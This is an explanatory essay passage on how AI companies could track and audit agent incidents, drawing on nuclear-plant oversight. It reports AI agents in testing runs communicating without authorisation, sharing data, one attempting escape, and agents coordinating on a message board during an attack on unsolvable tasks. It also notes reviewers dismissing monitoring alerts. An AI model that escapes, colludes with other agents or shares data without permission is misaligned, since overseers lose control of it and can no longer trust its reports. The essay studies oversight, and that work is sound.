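When OpenAI went back over the reasoning of agents in one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Trend analysis might have caught this problem earliest if each event had been coded by severity, since a simple monthly count would have looked reassuring.

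Coding by cause could have been even more useful, because a code such as "agent stuck on an impossible task" could have linked events that had little else in common. The agent that tried to escape on 8 May had a task that depended on files it couldn't open, and the first message on the board, on 12 May, was a request for another missing file. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the July attack were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution before they start.

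Outside scrutiny came only after the harm had occurred. OpenAI gave two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent review of the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so it was less independent than a government inspector. Anthropic planned a review by METR with access to all the transcripts from its incidents. These reviews can establish what went wrong in cases the companies already know about. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regularly check how a plant identifies and ranks its problems, whether or not there has been an accident.

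An outside auditor of an AI company could replay the original events, which is impossible at a nuclear plant. A plant's condition report is a few lines that somebody wrote about a valve, but an agent's log can contain every action it took and much of its reasoning. Auditors could draw a random sample of dismissed flags and unflagged runs and examine them as thoroughly as the incidents. They would probably find common mistakes, such as reviewers routinely excusing alerts from hacking tests. To find something as rare as six runs in 141,006, they would have to search all the logs, as Anthropic did in July.
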